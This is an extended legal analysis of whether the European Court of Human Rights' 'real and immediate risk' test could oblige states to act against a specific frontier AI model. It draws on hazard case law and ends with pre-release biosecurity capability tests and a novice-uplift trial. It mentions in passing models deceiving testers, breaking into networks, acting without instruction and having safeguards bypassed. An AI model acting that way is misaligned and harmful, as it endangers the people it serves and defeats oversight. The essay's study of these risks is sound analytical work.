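# When a specific frontier AI system could pose a real and immediate risk to life

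## The right to life and the "real and immediate risk" test

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life. The Convention is a treaty among the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, and people who believe one of those states has violated their rights can complain to the European Court of Human Rights. Article 2 forbids states to take life unlawfully. The Court has interpreted it as also requiring states to protect people from dangers the state did not create, such as a stalker, a violent husband or a mudslide.

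That duty is most demanding when the authorities know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to life. They must then act against that particular danger. The Court developed the test in a case about policing. Whether it could ever apply to an advanced AI model is an open question. The answer depends on what the authorities knew about one particular system and has little to do with how worried people are about AI in general.

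Human rights treaties bind states, and most AI developers are private companies. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) points out that international human rights law does not yet place legal obligations directly on such companies. A complaint in Strasbourg about a dangerous model would therefore be against a government that failed to act on the danger. The United States and Canada are not parties to the Convention, but events there can still serve as test cases for what a European state would have owed its people on the same facts.

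### Two duties

The Court divides the duty to protect life into two, as *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Stoyanova, 2023) explains in detail. Under the framework duty, a state must have laws, regulators and procedures that protect life in general. This duty applies at all times to any activity, public or private, in which life may be at risk. It requires only that the authorities knew, or were in a position to know, of a general problem, and the Court has set no minimum level of risk.

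The operational duty requires a state to take specific steps to protect life from a particular danger. It arises only when the authorities know or ought to know of a real and immediate risk.

The higher threshold helps the applicant in one way, because the link between the authorities' failure and the death is easier to see when they already knew who was in danger and from what. By contrast, someone who complains about a gap in the law must show that the gap led to the harm. The Court can examine the same failure under both duties.

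### *Osman* and its six questions

The test comes from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Osman v. The United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher named Paget-Lewis had become obsessed with a former pupil, Ahmed Osman. After a series of incidents that included attacks on the family's property, he wounded Ahmed and killed Ahmed's father. When he was arrested, he asked the police why they had not stopped him when he had given them "all the warning signs" (quoted from the judgment in Garahan, 2025, *Recognising the Imminence of Suicide Risk*).

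The Court held that a state breaches Article 2 if its authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's crimes, and failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it. The British government had argued that only gross negligence or wilful disregard should count, but the Court rejected that standard as too rigid. It also warned that "not every claimed risk to life" obliges the police to act, because human conduct is unpredictable and resources are limited.

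The Osmans, the first family to rely on the test, lost even though they could name the attacker and point to a series of earlier incidents. The vote was seventeen to three, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's summary of *Osman v. United Kingdom*. The Court could find no "decisive stage" at which the police knew, or should have known, that the Osmans' lives were in real and immediate danger. The family argued that the police could have searched Paget-Lewis's home, had him detained under mental health law, or looked harder for him when he disappeared. The judges doubted that any of these steps would have produced a result, and they accepted that the police had to respect the presumption of innocence.

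The Court did not write the test as a checklist, but it breaks down into six questions:

1. What did the authorities know, or what ought they to have known?
2. Was life at stake, as opposed to property, privacy or health in some lesser way?
3. Was the risk real?
4. Was it immediate?
5. Whose lives were at risk?
6. What could the authorities reasonably have done?

### What the state knew

Judges have to infer what a state knew from the available evidence. Stoyanova (2020), in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations*, lists the kinds of evidence the Court has accepted, which are national laws on the hazard, scientific research, official reports and letters between agencies. In one case, a child drowned in a water pit on a building site, and the Turkish government argued that it could not have foreseen the accident because work had only just begun. The Court answered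 that the authorities had issued the building permit. An AI regulator with a developer's test report in its files would find it at least as hard to claim ignorance.

"Ought to have known" is harder to interpret. Stoyanova finds three possible readings, which the Court has never sorted out. Suppose that a company's private tests show that its model can guide an amateur through making a lethal pathogen. If the authorities are judged only on the information they actually had, they are not responsible until somebody tells them. If they are judged on what they would have learned by doing their job properly, the answer depends on whether their job included asking for such results. If they are judged on whatever science could foresee at the time, published research on similar models might be enough to make them responsible, even if nobody in government had read it. The Court used the second reading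 in a British case about children whose stepfather abused them, where it said that an authority that did not know of abuse could still be responsible if reasonable enquiries would have revealed it. That reading probably matters most for AI, because so much of the evidence starts out inside companies.

Judges must also go by what the authorities knew at the time, without hindsight. If a model's test result in March was ambiguous and the model harmed someone in June, judges must still treat the March result as ambiguous.

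In principle, the applicant bears the burden of proof. Stoyanova explains that the Court is flexible about this, especially where the state holds evidence that the applicant cannot get. The Court may then expect the government to explain its failure to act. This reasoning is awkward to apply to AI because the developer, not the applicant or the state, usually knows most about a model. The case for shifting the burden looks strong only where a public body tested the model itself or had the power to demand the test results.

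### Whether life was at stake, and whether the risk was real

In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), the Grand Chamber, which hears the Court's most important cases, considered a father who shot his son at school. Three days earlier, the mother had reported him for rape, choking and daily threats, and the police had barred him from the home. The Court found no violation, by ten votes to seven. The authorities had recognised a danger of further violence, chiefly to the mother, but nothing they knew at the time pointed to a lethal attack on the children.

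*Failure to remove claims* (Deka Chambers, 2022) quotes a concurring opinion from that case, in which several judges stressed that Article 2 concerns a risk to life and "not a risk of any kind of violence". This excludes much alarming AI behaviour. A model that deceives its testers, steals money or breaks into a company's network has not by that alone put anyone's life in danger, and anyone who claims that it has must show how the behaviour could lead to a death.

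The test does not seem to require a human killer. The *Osman* formula mentions criminal acts, but the Court has since used the test where no particular person caused the harm. Druzin and colleagues note that the Court has also held that states have a duty to protect people from natural disasters. An AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions by itself to complete a task, such as running code or using websites, would not fall outside Article 2 merely because nobody had told it to do harm.

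The Court has never defined what makes a risk "real" or attached a percentage to it. One of its judges, in a dissent that Stoyanova cites, took the phrase to cover a risk that is substantial or significant and "not a remote or fanciful one". The English judge Lord Phillips, whom Deka Chambers quote, described the danger in *Osman* as "a very high degree of risk". He was describing "real and immediate" as a whole, though, and contrasting it with the lower threshold that applies when the state's own planned action creates the danger, so the two descriptions are closer than they look. A fairly modest probability might therefore count as real if there is solid evidence for it, but nobody can say how modest.

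### How soon is "immediate"?

"Immediate" has caused more trouble than any other word in the test. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, a case about a methane explosion at a rubbish tip, the Court treated the danger as immediate years before the explosion. But in *Fernandes de Oliveira v. Portugal* (2019), about a psychiatric patient who killed himself, the Court looked for worrying signs in the days just before his death and found none, although he had attempted suicide less than four weeks earlier.

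The Grand Chamber interpreted "immediate" more loosely in *Kurt*. It reasoned that domestic violence tends to escalate, so a record of abuse can reveal a danger to life even when nobody can predict the time and place of the attack. It also required the authorities to assess the risk themselves, without relying only on the victim's view of it. Stoyanova reads this flexibility as limited to domestic violence, and Garahan treats it as an exception to an otherwise strict rule. British courts have gone further. In *Rabone v. Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012), Lord Dyson took "immediate" to mean "present and continuing".

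The Court returned to the strict reading in *Hasani v. Sweden* (2025). A young asylum seeker from Afghanistan, with a degenerative eye disease and a history of mental illness, had reportedly run in front of a truck in February 2017 and tried to throw himself over a balcony that July. In two asylum interviews he said that he would kill himself rather than go back. He died by suicide in September, the day after officials formally notified him of his deportation. The Court found no breach because he had shown no signs of being suicidal at his last meeting with the Swedish Migration Agency, but three judges dissented.

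In *Hasani v. Sweden*, an article on the judgment, Ismayilova (2025) objects that the Court looked only at the final days of a danger that had lasted for months. She argues that suicidal states come and go, so a calm last meeting proves little. Garahan makes a similar complaint about deaths in prison, where the Court looks for a "decisive stage" and gives too little weight to a long psychiatric history. They have a point. A danger that officials have had on file for months does not disappear because one interview went calmly. But Stoyanova, who finds the Court's use of "immediate" haphazard, still sees a purpose in the requirement, because protective steps often restrict other people's rights or the freedom of the person at risk, and requiring immediacy keeps the state from intruding whenever something might go wrong.

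This disagreement matters for AI because nothing visible may change before someone uses a model to cause harm. A model that can help someone build a weapon can do so whenever it is available. On the British reading, such a risk could count as immediate from the day of release. On the approach in *Hasani*, a claimant would need some further event close to the harm, such as a user starting to carry out a plan or an AI agent already inside a hospital's computers.

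A claimant could rely on the looser reading of the test in *Kurt*. Garahan traces that reading to two features of domestic violence: the victims depend on others to protect them, and the attacks are unpredictable. She wants the Court to extend it to mentally ill offenders for the same reasons. The claimant could argue that both features also apply to people a dangerous model could harm. This argument is weaker because the Court had decades of research on how domestic violence escalates, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

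### Whose lives, and what the authorities could do

The *Osman* test refers to an "identified individual", which would exclude most AI cases, but later judgments are wider. In *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), prisoners on leave had killed a passer-by, and the Court accepted that the relevant risk was to the public at large, though it found no violation by Italy. In *Ribcheva and Others v. Bulgaria* (2021), it stated explicitly that the operational duty can cover people who cannot be identified in advance. It gave three examples: violent prisoners on release, a mentally disturbed person with a known tendency to violence, and a terrorist group that the authorities suspect of preparing an attack in a given area. Stoyanova objects that the Court listed situations without giving a principle, so it is unclear whether the list is closed. In each example, though, the authorities can identify the source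 of the danger, even if not the victim. A specific AI system would fit that pattern, although the Court's examples are all people.

Membership of an endangered group is a harder case. When unknown killers were murdering Kurdish public figures in Turkey, the Court found no violation over the death of a lawyer for a pro-Kurdish party, because the authorities had not known of a threat to that lawyer in particular. Yet in *Mahmut Kaya v. Turkey*, which Ismayilova considers the better model, it found a real and immediate risk to a doctor, even though thousands of others may have been in similar danger. He stood out because he was known for treating members of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. On Stoyanova's reading of the cases, general awareness that a kind of harm occurs is not enough to trigger the operational duty.

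Even if every other part of the test goes against it, a state is responsible only if it failed to take measures that it could reasonably have taken. A government that takes sensible measures has complied even if they fail. The measures required must lie within the authorities' powers and must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. In *Kurt*, the judges linked this to the framework duty, because whether officials have adequate powers at the critical moment depends on the laws that the state has passed. A government with no legal power to stop a dangerous model might therefore meet its duty to take protective measures but breach the framework duty.

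### What a frontier AI system is

The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions. A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the tools, safeguards and access rules around it. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to stop a model from causing harm. A model that is dangerous with weak safeguards can be tolerable with strong ones.

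The model itself consists of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can block a user, change a filter or switch the model off. Other developers publish the weights, and anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it privately and strip out many of its safeguards. No one can recall the copies. The same is true of stolen weights. The difference between hosted and published weights is close to decisive for the last of the six questions, because a government can order a company to withdraw a model from its own servers, but an order that comes after publication may achieve very little.

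Before release, developers usually test a model for dangerous capabilities. They might ask it to plan the production of a virus, or have it try to break into a practice network. They run some tests with the safeguards off to measure what the model can do at all, and others with the safeguards on to measure what an ordinary user could get from it. Only the tests with safeguards on bear directly on the danger to the public, unless the weights are likely to leave the developer's control. A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one, because the testers may not have tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.

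Companies often release a model gradually. They may use it internally first, then offer it to selected customers, then to everyone. They keep changing the system afterwards, and can tighten a filter overnight without touching the weights, or train the model further and release a new version. The Council of Europe similarly describes the life of an AI system as stages, from design and testing to operation and retirement, that need not come in order and may start again after a substantial change. Any claim about what a state knew therefore has to specify the version, the date and the safeguards in place.

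### Why a forecast fails

Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A hypothetical court claim based on that finding can be compared with a claim about a single system.

| Question | "AI may cause human extinction" | What a claim about one system would have to add |
|---|---|---|
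| Knowledge | Governments have heard the warning, but it describes a general problem | An agency received a specific finding, or had a duty to ask for it |
| Life | Plainly at stake | A route from this system's abilities or conduct to deaths |
| Real | Experts disagree about the probability | Tests, an incident or other evidence about this version and its safeguards |
| Immediate | No date, and no event under way | People can misuse the system now, or it is already acting |
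| Whose lives | Everyone's | A person, a group, or the public within reach of an identified source |
| Reasonable steps | No particular measure follows | A step within the state's powers that might have reduced this danger |

The forecast describes a risk to life, but clearly not an immediate one. It also doesn't identify a particular step that a court could say officials should have taken. Whether the risk is "real" is debatable. A danger that many specialists take seriously is hard to call fanciful, but Druzin and colleagues concede that there is no scientific consensus on its probability.

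They argue that the *Osman* threshold is the wrong one, because a law that can respond only to real and immediate risks is of little use against grave but uncertain dangers. They would instead apply the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the damage could be irreversible. To support this, they cite the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a different treaty and refers to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, as well as Strasbourg judgments about dangerous activities such as waste sites and reservoirs.

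Stoyanova takes the opposite view of the Convention. She reasons that these duties are preventive rather than precautionary, meaning that they deal with known or knowable risks, because a state's responsibility depends on what it knew or ought to have known. She seems to be right about the operational duty. The Strasbourg cases that Druzin and colleagues rely on mostly concern general regulation, and they too want states to regulate, through licensing, supervision and continuing risk assessment. If their argument succeeds, it would oblige governments to pass laws on AI, but not to stop a particular model.

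### Has a court applied the test to AI?

No court appears to have applied the *Osman* test to an AI system. The Council of Europe's online guidance, *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, treats such cases as still to come, saying that the Court is "expected to apply" the Convention to them. It also cites *Osman* for the point that states may have to take operational steps against foreseeable risks. Of the judgments it lists on new technology, the closest to AI is *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which concerned facial recognition and was decided on privacy and free expression grounds. The Council of Europe's handbook has chapters on AI in courts, policing, border control, elections, healthcare, welfare, schools and employment, but none on frontier systems.

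The first claimant would have to argue by analogy from cases about stalkers, prisoners, psychiatric patients and industrial hazards. The industrial hazard cases are probably the closest, because in those cases officials knew about a dangerous thing, and it threatened whoever lived nearby.

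## What the European Court required when officials knew of a hazard

*Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) is probably the best precedent a claimant could cite. It concerned a rubbish tip that four districts of Istanbul had used since 1972. The tip lay on a slope above a valley, and over the years people built houses there without permission, until the nearest stood fifty metres from the waste. The Grand Chamber set out who had learned what about the tip, and when.

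In April 1991 the district council of Ümraniye, which wanted damages from the other councils, asked a local court to appoint experts to inspect the site. They reported on 7 May that the rotting waste was producing methane, which can explode when it mixes with air, and that the tip had no means of preventing an explosion. The four councils received the report on 27 May, the provincial governor on 7 June and the Prime Minister's Environment Office on 18 June. The Environment Office told the local authorities to fix the problems. Three of the councils, including Istanbul City Council, instead asked a court to set the report aside because the experts had worked without their knowledge, and then let the case lapse. In 1992 the city council, which was planning modern sites due for completion in 1993, also opposed Ümraniye's mayor when he tried to have the tip closed temporarily.

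The methane exploded on 28 April 1993. A landslide of garbage buried about ten homes and killed thirty-nine people, including nine relatives of the applicant, Maşallah Öneryıldız.

Turkey argued that the danger had not been immediate, and that clearing a slum and moving a twenty-year-old tip were matters for long-term policy. The Court replied that the risk had existed well before the experts described it and could only have grown while the site kept operating in the same conditions. It did not require anyone to have predicted the date. Officials at several levels knew of the danger by 27 May 1991 at the latest, and the departments that ran the tip must have known of it earlier, because regulations already dealt with methane. Judges Türmen and Maruste, who had disagreed with the majority on Article 2 at an earlier stage of the case, also accepted in their *Partly Dissenting Opinion* (2002)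 that the experts' report showed a real and immediate danger.

The judges said Turkey could have installed a gas-extraction system, which Turkish regulations required anyway and which would not have cost an excessive amount. They did not say that it should have cleared the slum. By not installing the system, Turkey failed to deal with a known danger. It also failed to maintain working regulation, because it let the tip open and operate in breach of technical standards and without coherent supervision.

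### Warnings without a date

Turkey had set up the tip itself, and the Court counted that against it. A government will rarely have built the AI model a claimant complains about, so *Case of Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), which concerned a natural danger, is useful.

Tyrnauz, a town of about 25,000 people in the Caucasus, had suffered mudslides almost every year since 1937. In August 1999 one wrecked a new protective dam. Ten days later the director of the Mountain Institute, a state agency that monitored such hazards, wrote to the president of the local republic asking for emergency repairs and a warning system. In January 2000 the acting director told the republic's prime minister that rebuilding the dam did not look feasible, and that observation posts upriver were needed to avoid casualties. He asked for 100,000 roubles. In March the head of the district administration warned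 the prime minister that another mudslide could bring record losses and probably deaths. The institute repeated its request at the disaster relief ministry on 7 July.

Nobody set up the posts. Mud hit the town on the night of 18 July and again, with more force, the next afternoon, when many residents had returned to their homes. Eight people died by the official count, and the applicants said nineteen more were missing. That December the district administration stated in writing that it had received no warning of a mudslide in two years, although its own head had sent one in March.

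The Court thought the mudslide's strength was irrelevant, though Russia had called it an act of God too strong for anyone to foresee. Because the defences were in ruins, any mudslide could have devastated Tyrnauz, and the warnings had made clear what needed to be done and by when. The judges gave states more latitude over natural hazards than over man-made ones, but Russia had taken no measures before the disaster and never explained why. They also noted that money for new defences became available in 2001, which suggested that the government could have found it earlier.

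The Court classed Russia's failure as a breach of the framework duty, though the warnings look specific enough for the operational duty too. It asked whether the hazard was imminent and clearly identifiable, instead of working through the *Osman* formula. A claimant in an AI case who was unsure of proving a "real and immediate risk" could therefore plead the case under both duties. Scientists who warned a ministry that a model's safeguards had failed would not need to predict the attack that might follow, as long as they explained what was broken and what would help.

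### A gun that the police could have taken

Officials in Finland had much less information. In *Case of Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), the Court found a violation although it decided that they had not known of a real and immediate risk to anyone.

On Friday 19 September 2008, police in Kauhajoki learned of videos in which a 22-year-old student fired a gun at a shooting range. He had posted them with pictures of himself holding a handgun and texts about war and dying, and he belonged to an online group named after the Columbine school massacre. Several officers thought he was imitating a man who had carried out a school killing in Finland less than a year before. He had held a licence for his gun since August. They got permission to take the gun, but he had left town for the weekend. On Monday a detective chief inspector interviewed him for about fifteen minutes, gave him a verbal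 warning and let him keep the gun. On Tuesday morning he killed ten people at his college and then himself.

A Finnish appeal court convicted the inspector of negligent breach of duty. Finnish law let the police seize a gun temporarily on fairly weak grounds, and the postings provided such grounds. But the court held that the inspector had no reason to foresee a massacre and that his mistake had not caused it.

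The Strasbourg judges accepted this. They saw a substantial difference between strange postings that threatened nobody and the killing of people at a particular place. They also thought it possible that the student had decided to kill only after the interview. On these facts, the police had no operational duty to protect the victims or the other students and staff.

The majority then considered whether officials should have seized the gun. Any misuse of a firearm, deliberate or careless, can kill. The state decides who may own one and on what conditions, so officials must intervene when they learn of facts that raise "concrete suspicions" that an owner no longer meets those conditions. Here the law allowed officials to seize the gun, and some had already tried to. Seizing it would hardly have interfered with anyone's rights. The majority therefore found that Finland had breached a "special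 duty of diligence".

In effect, the Court asked whether this man was still fit to own a gun instead of whether he was about to kill. The police had no good evidence about whether he was about to kill, but they had more than enough reason to doubt his fitness to own a gun.

The Court also applied a lenient test of causation, under which the measure that the police neglected needed only "a real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. It endorsed the Finnish finding that the failure to seize the gun had not caused the killings, yet it found a sufficient causal link to compensate one applicant for the financial support he lost when his mother died. These two positions are difficult to reconcile, as Judge Eicke pointed out in his dissent on this part of the case.

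Eicke's main objection was that the Court had invented a duty. Earlier judgments about protecting the public at large concerned people such as prisoners on leave or a police officer with a service weapon, where the state had helped to create the danger. This student was not in custody and had passed a proper licensing check. Eicke feared that officials who supervise lawful but dangerous activities would now face liability whenever they were not cautious enough. *An Endeavor Towards More Situational Positive Obligations Stemming from Article 2* (Pekkarinen, 2020) presents the judgment as a move towards duties that depend more on the situation. If that reading is right, an AI claimant would want to rely on the broad reach that worried Eicke.

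### Is a licensed model like the gun?

Suppose a regulator allows a company to offer a model on condition that its safeguards block help with biological weapons. Researchers then send the regulator good evidence that ordinary users can bypass those safeguards. Under the reasoning in *Kotilainen*, serious doubt about whether the model still met the condition would be enough to require some action from the regulator, even if it knew of no plot.

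A claim is weaker if the state inspects models but does not license them. A public institute that tests models by agreement with their developers may know a great deal, but if it cannot set conditions or stop a release, then unlike the Finnish police, it isn't responsible for upholding any requirements. A claimant would have to argue that the government should have given somebody the power to act on the institute's findings, which is a complaint about the framework.

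This could reward a government for not licensing AI at all. The Court has partly prevented that by requiring states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, but running a frontier model may not count as one. The judges had no doubt about firearms. In 2019, however, as Eicke pointed out, the Grand Chamber left open whether driving a car was a particularly dangerous activity, even though cars kill people every day. People use general-purpose models mostly for harmless work, and much of the misuse, such as cheating in an exam, cannot kill anyone. A claimant would therefore do better to describe the activity narrowly, as offering the public a model with a demonstrated ability to help make a lethal pathogen.

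The comparison is weakest on the remedy. Taking a gun from one student interrupts his hobby for a while, but taking a popular model offline cuts off all its users and damages the developer's business, so a court would have to weigh competing interests that hardly arose in the Finnish case. A stricter filter or the suspension of one risky feature would be closer to taking the gun. A court that followed *Kotilainen* closely would probably ask why the regulator had not tried those measures, and it might not go any further.

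### Toxic waste and scientific doubt

The fourth hazard was less well understood. *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) concerned the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires, an area of ninety municipalities in the provinces of Naples and Caserta that is home to about 2.9 million people. For decades criminal groups, small companies and residents had dumped, buried or burned waste there, some of it highly toxic.

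The Italian authorities had known about the illegal dumping of hazardous waste since at least 1988, but the first investigations began only in 1993. In 1996 a parliamentary commission found no plan for supervision or clean-up. It also reported that cancer death rates had doubled in the thirty-five municipalities covered by one local health authority. The next year an informer told a second commission about the systematic burial of hazardous waste. In 1998 that commission called for research into whether the waste was causing the cancers. The state kept the informer's statements secret until 2013.

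Six years later a prosecutor told a third commission that there were still no epidemiological studies of the health effects. His office had once seized a dump because barrels of toxic waste were buried there, and had contacted the authorities responsible for decontamination. They replied that they did not know where in Italy to put the waste, and nothing further happened.

The tip, the mudslide and the gun had all killed people before the Court ruled. The evidence of harm in the Terra dei Fuochi was statistical. A 2004 study in *The Lancet Oncology* found that cancer mortality had been rising for decades in part of the area. One author thought the data suggested that the waste was a cause, and both wanted the link investigated urgently. The waste may well have killed many people, but nobody could count the deaths as officials had in Istanbul.

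The Court still found a violation of Article 2. The vote was unanimous, according to its press release, *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping*. The Registry's summary at the head of the judgment describes the risk as "sufficiently serious, genuine, ascertainable and imminent". It adds that uncertainty about the pollution's precise effects on an applicant's health did not remove the duty to protect. Italy had failed to respond with the diligence that such a serious situation required. *Putting Out Fires* (FTB Chambers, 2025) describes this as the first time the Court had found a breach of Article 2 in a case about environmental pollution.

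Because the illness may take decades to appear, "imminent" makes sense only if it refers to the exposure, which was already happening. Read that way, it is close to Lord Dyson's "present and continuing". In *Hasani*, the same year, the Court had looked for signs of danger at one man's last meeting with officials. Comparison with the residents of Campania would help a claimant in an AI case much more than comparison with that man.

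### Would a precautionary rule ask for more?

Lawyers most often invoke the precautionary principle in environmental regulation. Druzin and colleagues contend that it has become a general principle of international law and now extends to any threat to humanity's existence. They argue that the right to life then makes it a positive obligation to regulate, and that states have not met this obligation because neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI deals directly with the risk of extinction. They acknowledge that the principle's exact legal content is still disputed.

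*Cannavacciuolo* is the most helpful judgment for people who argue that AI endangers life, because the Court refused to accept uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing. But the uncertainty in that case was limited to how much of the illness came from the waste. The waste was known to be in the ground, people were burning more of it every day, and cancer mortality had risen. In the case of extinction by AI, scientists disagree about whether the hazard will ever exist. The judgment therefore supports someone who can show that a model already in use has a lethal ability, even if they cannot say how often people will exploit it, but it offers little to someone who fears a model that nobody has built.

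*Kotilainen* also seems precautionary, and the judges called seizing the gun a measure of precaution, but the low threshold for seizure came from Finnish law. Eicke thought that a national parliament could choose such a rule but that the Court should not create one for every member state. Even the majority repeated that not every potential risk to life obliges a state to act.

Druzin and colleagues may not need the precautionary principle to reach their conclusion. The framework duty does not depend on immediate danger, and the Court held in *Öneryıldız* that rules for a dangerous activity must reflect its potential risk to life. States must therefore already regulate frontier AI if it is such an activity. If it isn't, the precautionary principle seems unlikely to persuade a court whose four findings all started from a hazard that could be inspected in person.

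Their other standard comes from General Comment 36, in which the UN Human Rights Committee interpreted the right to life under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United States and Canada are parties to that treaty. The Committee says the duty to protect life covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", which need not be immediate, and that a state can breach the duty even if nobody dies. A general comment is guidance and does not bind the Strasbourg court.

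The wording would probably not have changed the result in any of the four cases. The dangers in Istanbul, Tyrnauz and Campania were foreseeable on any definition. In the Finnish case, the Court found a violation even though it held that the school killing was not reasonably foreseeable. The Committee might reply that the student was a foreseeable threat even if the killing was not, and the judges accepted that some facts suggested this. At least for licensed weapons, the Court may already require more than the UN standard does.

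The two standards would lead to different conclusions in a situation that none of the judgments covers. Suppose a developer's results suggest that its next model, still in training, will be able to do something lethal that the present one cannot. That threat is reasonably foreseeable, but it is hard to call it immediate while there is nothing for anyone to misuse.

### What carries over to software

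Written evidence of what officials knew is the part of these cases that applies most readily to AI. A test report that reaches a ministry can establish knowledge of a danger as the experts' report of May 1991 did, and a government will not escape liability by disputing it half-heartedly or by arguing about which agency is responsible. The outcome is less clear when the information never reaches the agency that could act on it. Police elsewhere in Finland had learned in 2002 that the same student was planning a school shooting, and the Court did not treat the lack of nationwide sharing of such records as a defect in the framework. A government whose testing institute knew of a danger while its regulator did not would cite that part of the judgment. The claimant would answer with *Öneryıldız*, where the Court counted the knowledge of several different offices against the state.

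Large numbers of unnamed victims are no obstacle either, as the case of the 2.9 million residents of the Terra dei Fuochi shows. But each of these hazards threatened people in a particular place: the houses below the tip, the town beside the river, the college or the listed municipalities. The people at risk from a model on the internet are not confined to one area. A claimant could sometimes identify a narrower group, such as the patients of a hospital whose network an AI agent has entered. Otherwise the people at risk are more or less everybody, and none of these judgments goes that far.

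The reasoning about the tip's growing danger applies only partly to AI models. Methane builds up while officials do nothing, but the danger from a model can rise or fall. Repairing a filter lowers it, and a newly published way around the filter raises it. A test result therefore goes out of date much faster than an engineer's report on a tip. Claimants would need recent evidence, and so would a government that relied on reassuring test results in its defence.

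The judges could also rely on settled knowledge. Turkish regulations set out how to vent a tip, and mudslides had been recorded in Tyrnauz for more than sixty years. A model released a few months ago has no such history, and there is no accepted engineering standard for which test score makes it too dangerous to offer. A court would have to rely on experts who disagree, and these judgments suggest that it would then leave the government more choice over what to do.

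A further difficulty is that many of the ways a model could lead to deaths depend on someone deciding to use it for harm, whereas methane explodes without anyone choosing it. The Court declined to find that the Finnish police should have predicted such a decision, even though they had met the man in person. An AI agent that causes harm without being instructed to would be more like the methane at the tip in this respect, though its behaviour is much harder to predict.

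In three of the cases, officials had failed to take a modest measure: installing a gas-extraction system, setting up a few observation posts, or confiscating one gun. Developers can often change a hosted model just as easily. For an open-weight model, a comparable measure is possible only before publication, so a claimant would have to prove what officials knew by that date.

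## Dangerous abilities found in testing before release

In June 2025, OpenAI executives warned that the company's next models would probably soon reach its high-risk category for biological weapons. Fortune (2025) reported that such models might enable people with no scientific background to make dangerous biological agents. The warning gave governments one company's forecast but no information about a particular system, because OpenAI had not yet released the models.

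Four weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company treated the agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and switched on extra safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4 that May. Officials could now read about a named system with a release date and a known set of safeguards. Whether that amounted to knowing of a danger to life depends on what a company means by "High" and how it decides that a model has reached that level.

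### How OpenAI sets its thresholds

Of the abilities developers test for, help with biological weapons leads most directly to deaths. A capability threshold is a level of such an ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a model released on 3 September 2026, defines the company's two thresholds for biology. A model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without a human.

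OpenAI assumes that novices are held back mainly by a lack of practical laboratory skill, including know-how that people rarely write down. Since it can't reasonably ask volunteers to make a weapon, it asks the model what went wrong in failed experiments and compares the answers with those of experts. On three of the four tests for High, the model must beat roughly the score of an expert who did better than 80% of the others. On the fourth, which covers obscure know-how, it must beat the score the experts would get if they voted on each answer.

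| Test | Questions | Mark to beat | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Obscure practical know-how | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is an upper limit because OpenAI counts every refusal as a success, since a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may know the answers. Astra beats the mark on three tests with this adjustment and on two without it. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High, but added that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. It suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed have become too easy to be informative. Astra passed none of the four current tests for Critical, although OpenAI calls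 the pass marks for those tests preliminary.

A claimant who relied on the High rating would therefore be relying on a safety margin. Given the rating, a government could not say that nobody had raised the possibility. But the rating doesn't establish that an ordinary user of Astra is any more likely to succeed, because explaining why an experiment failed is a different skill from carrying one out. The 36 virologists who took the first test averaged 22%, but most of them are presumably still far more capable in a laboratory than a novice with a chatbot.

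### What happened when novices tried

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which assigned 77 novices to work with AI models and 76 to work with the internet only. All attempted laboratory tasks from a research workflow that ends in the production of a virus. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

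Four people in the AI group managed it (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 40 of 64 without. That difference was significant, but it was one of several comparisons and leaves out everyone who dropped out.

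This trial is weaker support than it looks for a government accused of ignoring a dangerous model, though such a government would certainly cite it. So few people in either group finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having cut a novice's chances by three quarters or having more than doubled them. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are well behind those anyone can now use. Finally, it measured how typical participants did, while an attack might need only one unusually able and persistent person, and five participants finished the core tasks without AI.

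The question tests are up to date but provide little evidence of what a person can do at a laboratory bench. The trial measured this directly, but with models that are now old. OpenAI has begun to fill part of this gap with two newer tests, which Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. One measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow a model can carry out alone, using three harmless organisms. In the other, which OpenAI calls exploratory, the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments. Neither test involves novices working in a laboratory.

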